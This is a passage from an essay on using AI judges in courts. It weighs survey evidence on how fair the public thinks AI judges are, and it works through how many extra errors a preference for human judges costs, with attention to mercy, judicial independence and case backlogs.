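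### What the public thinks is fair

Chen and colleagues tested whether Americans see AI judges as fair. Participants read about a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a sentencing. The researchers varied whether the judge was a person or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand.

People considered human judges fairer on average. But a hearing and an understandable decision each made both AI and human judges seem fairer, and in some comparisons, an AI judge that offered these seemed as fair as a human judge who did not. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues also found that the gap in perceived fairness seemed to depend more on beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judge was than on beliefs about whether the judge understood the litigant or let him speak. This finding is only suggestive, but if it is right, good evidence that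 AI was more accurate could shrink the gap.

In a later survey, *Algorithms in the Court* (2024) by Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel, respondents generally considered it fairer for judges to use algorithms to help gather information than to help analyse it or choose a decision. Quebec's judicial guidelines make a similar distinction between reporting what someone said and deciding what is credible.

These studies help a court predict how people will react, which matters because people who think a court is unfair may be less willing to obey it. They do not show whether the risk of error is acceptable:

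- Participants read short stories and had nothing at stake, while an actual defendant might lose his home or his freedom.
- Their opinions may depend on false beliefs about accuracy.
- A court could make people feel heard by holding a hearing that had no effect on the result.
- The majority may accept errors that fall mostly on a minority.

For the same reasons, public disapproval does not show that a risk is unacceptable.

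### How many errors a human decision is worth

Anyone who prefers human judges despite their higher error rate accepts that some people will suffer wrong decisions as a result. We can ask how many. Suppose that judges err in 5% of cases and a system has proved to err in 2%, so that insisting on judges produces three extra errors for every 100 people. If every error harms the person before the court, each person pays an average price for having a human judge:

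| What a wrong decision costs | Average price per person |
|---|---|
| A $200 fine | $6 |
| 30 days in jail | About 22 hours in jail |
| 10 years in prison | About 110 days in prison |

Many people might reasonably pay $6 to have a person hear them, but far fewer would accept 110 days in prison for that. Being heard by a person probably also matters more to someone facing ten years in prison than to someone with a parking fine. Tasioulas's argument can therefore justify human judges in serious cases only if the value of the process grows about as fast as the harm from a mistake.

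Mercy is different because it affects what counts as an error. In 10,000 cases, the judges in this example depart from the law or the facts 500 times and the system 200 times. If 100 of the judges' departures were justified acts of mercy, and the system failed to show mercy in those same cases, then the judges made 400 errors and the system made 300. The gap falls from 300 errors to 100. A supporter of human judges could make this argument much stronger by showing how many departures are justified, but nobody has good figures.

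If decisions seem unfair because people mistakenly believe judges are more accurate, that perception may justify accepting few extra errors, if any, and it would be better to correct the belief. Judicial independence could justify more errors, but no one can express its value as a number of errors per case. Independence benefits everyone a little, including people who never go to court, while the extra errors harm only those who do and the people affected by their cases.

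If AI could resolve some disputes faster, keeping human judges for them would also make people wait longer, sometimes in jail. Buckland, a former British justice secretary, notes that the Crown Courts in England and Wales ended 2022 with more than 60,000 outstanding cases.

Letting each litigant choose between a human and an AI judge would place the added risk of error on those who think a human judge is worth it. That would work for Lat's traffic ticket, where the only other party is the government that runs the court. In most lawsuits, though, one side's choice exposes the other side to the same risk, and in criminal cases a wrongful release may harm someone who had no part in the case.
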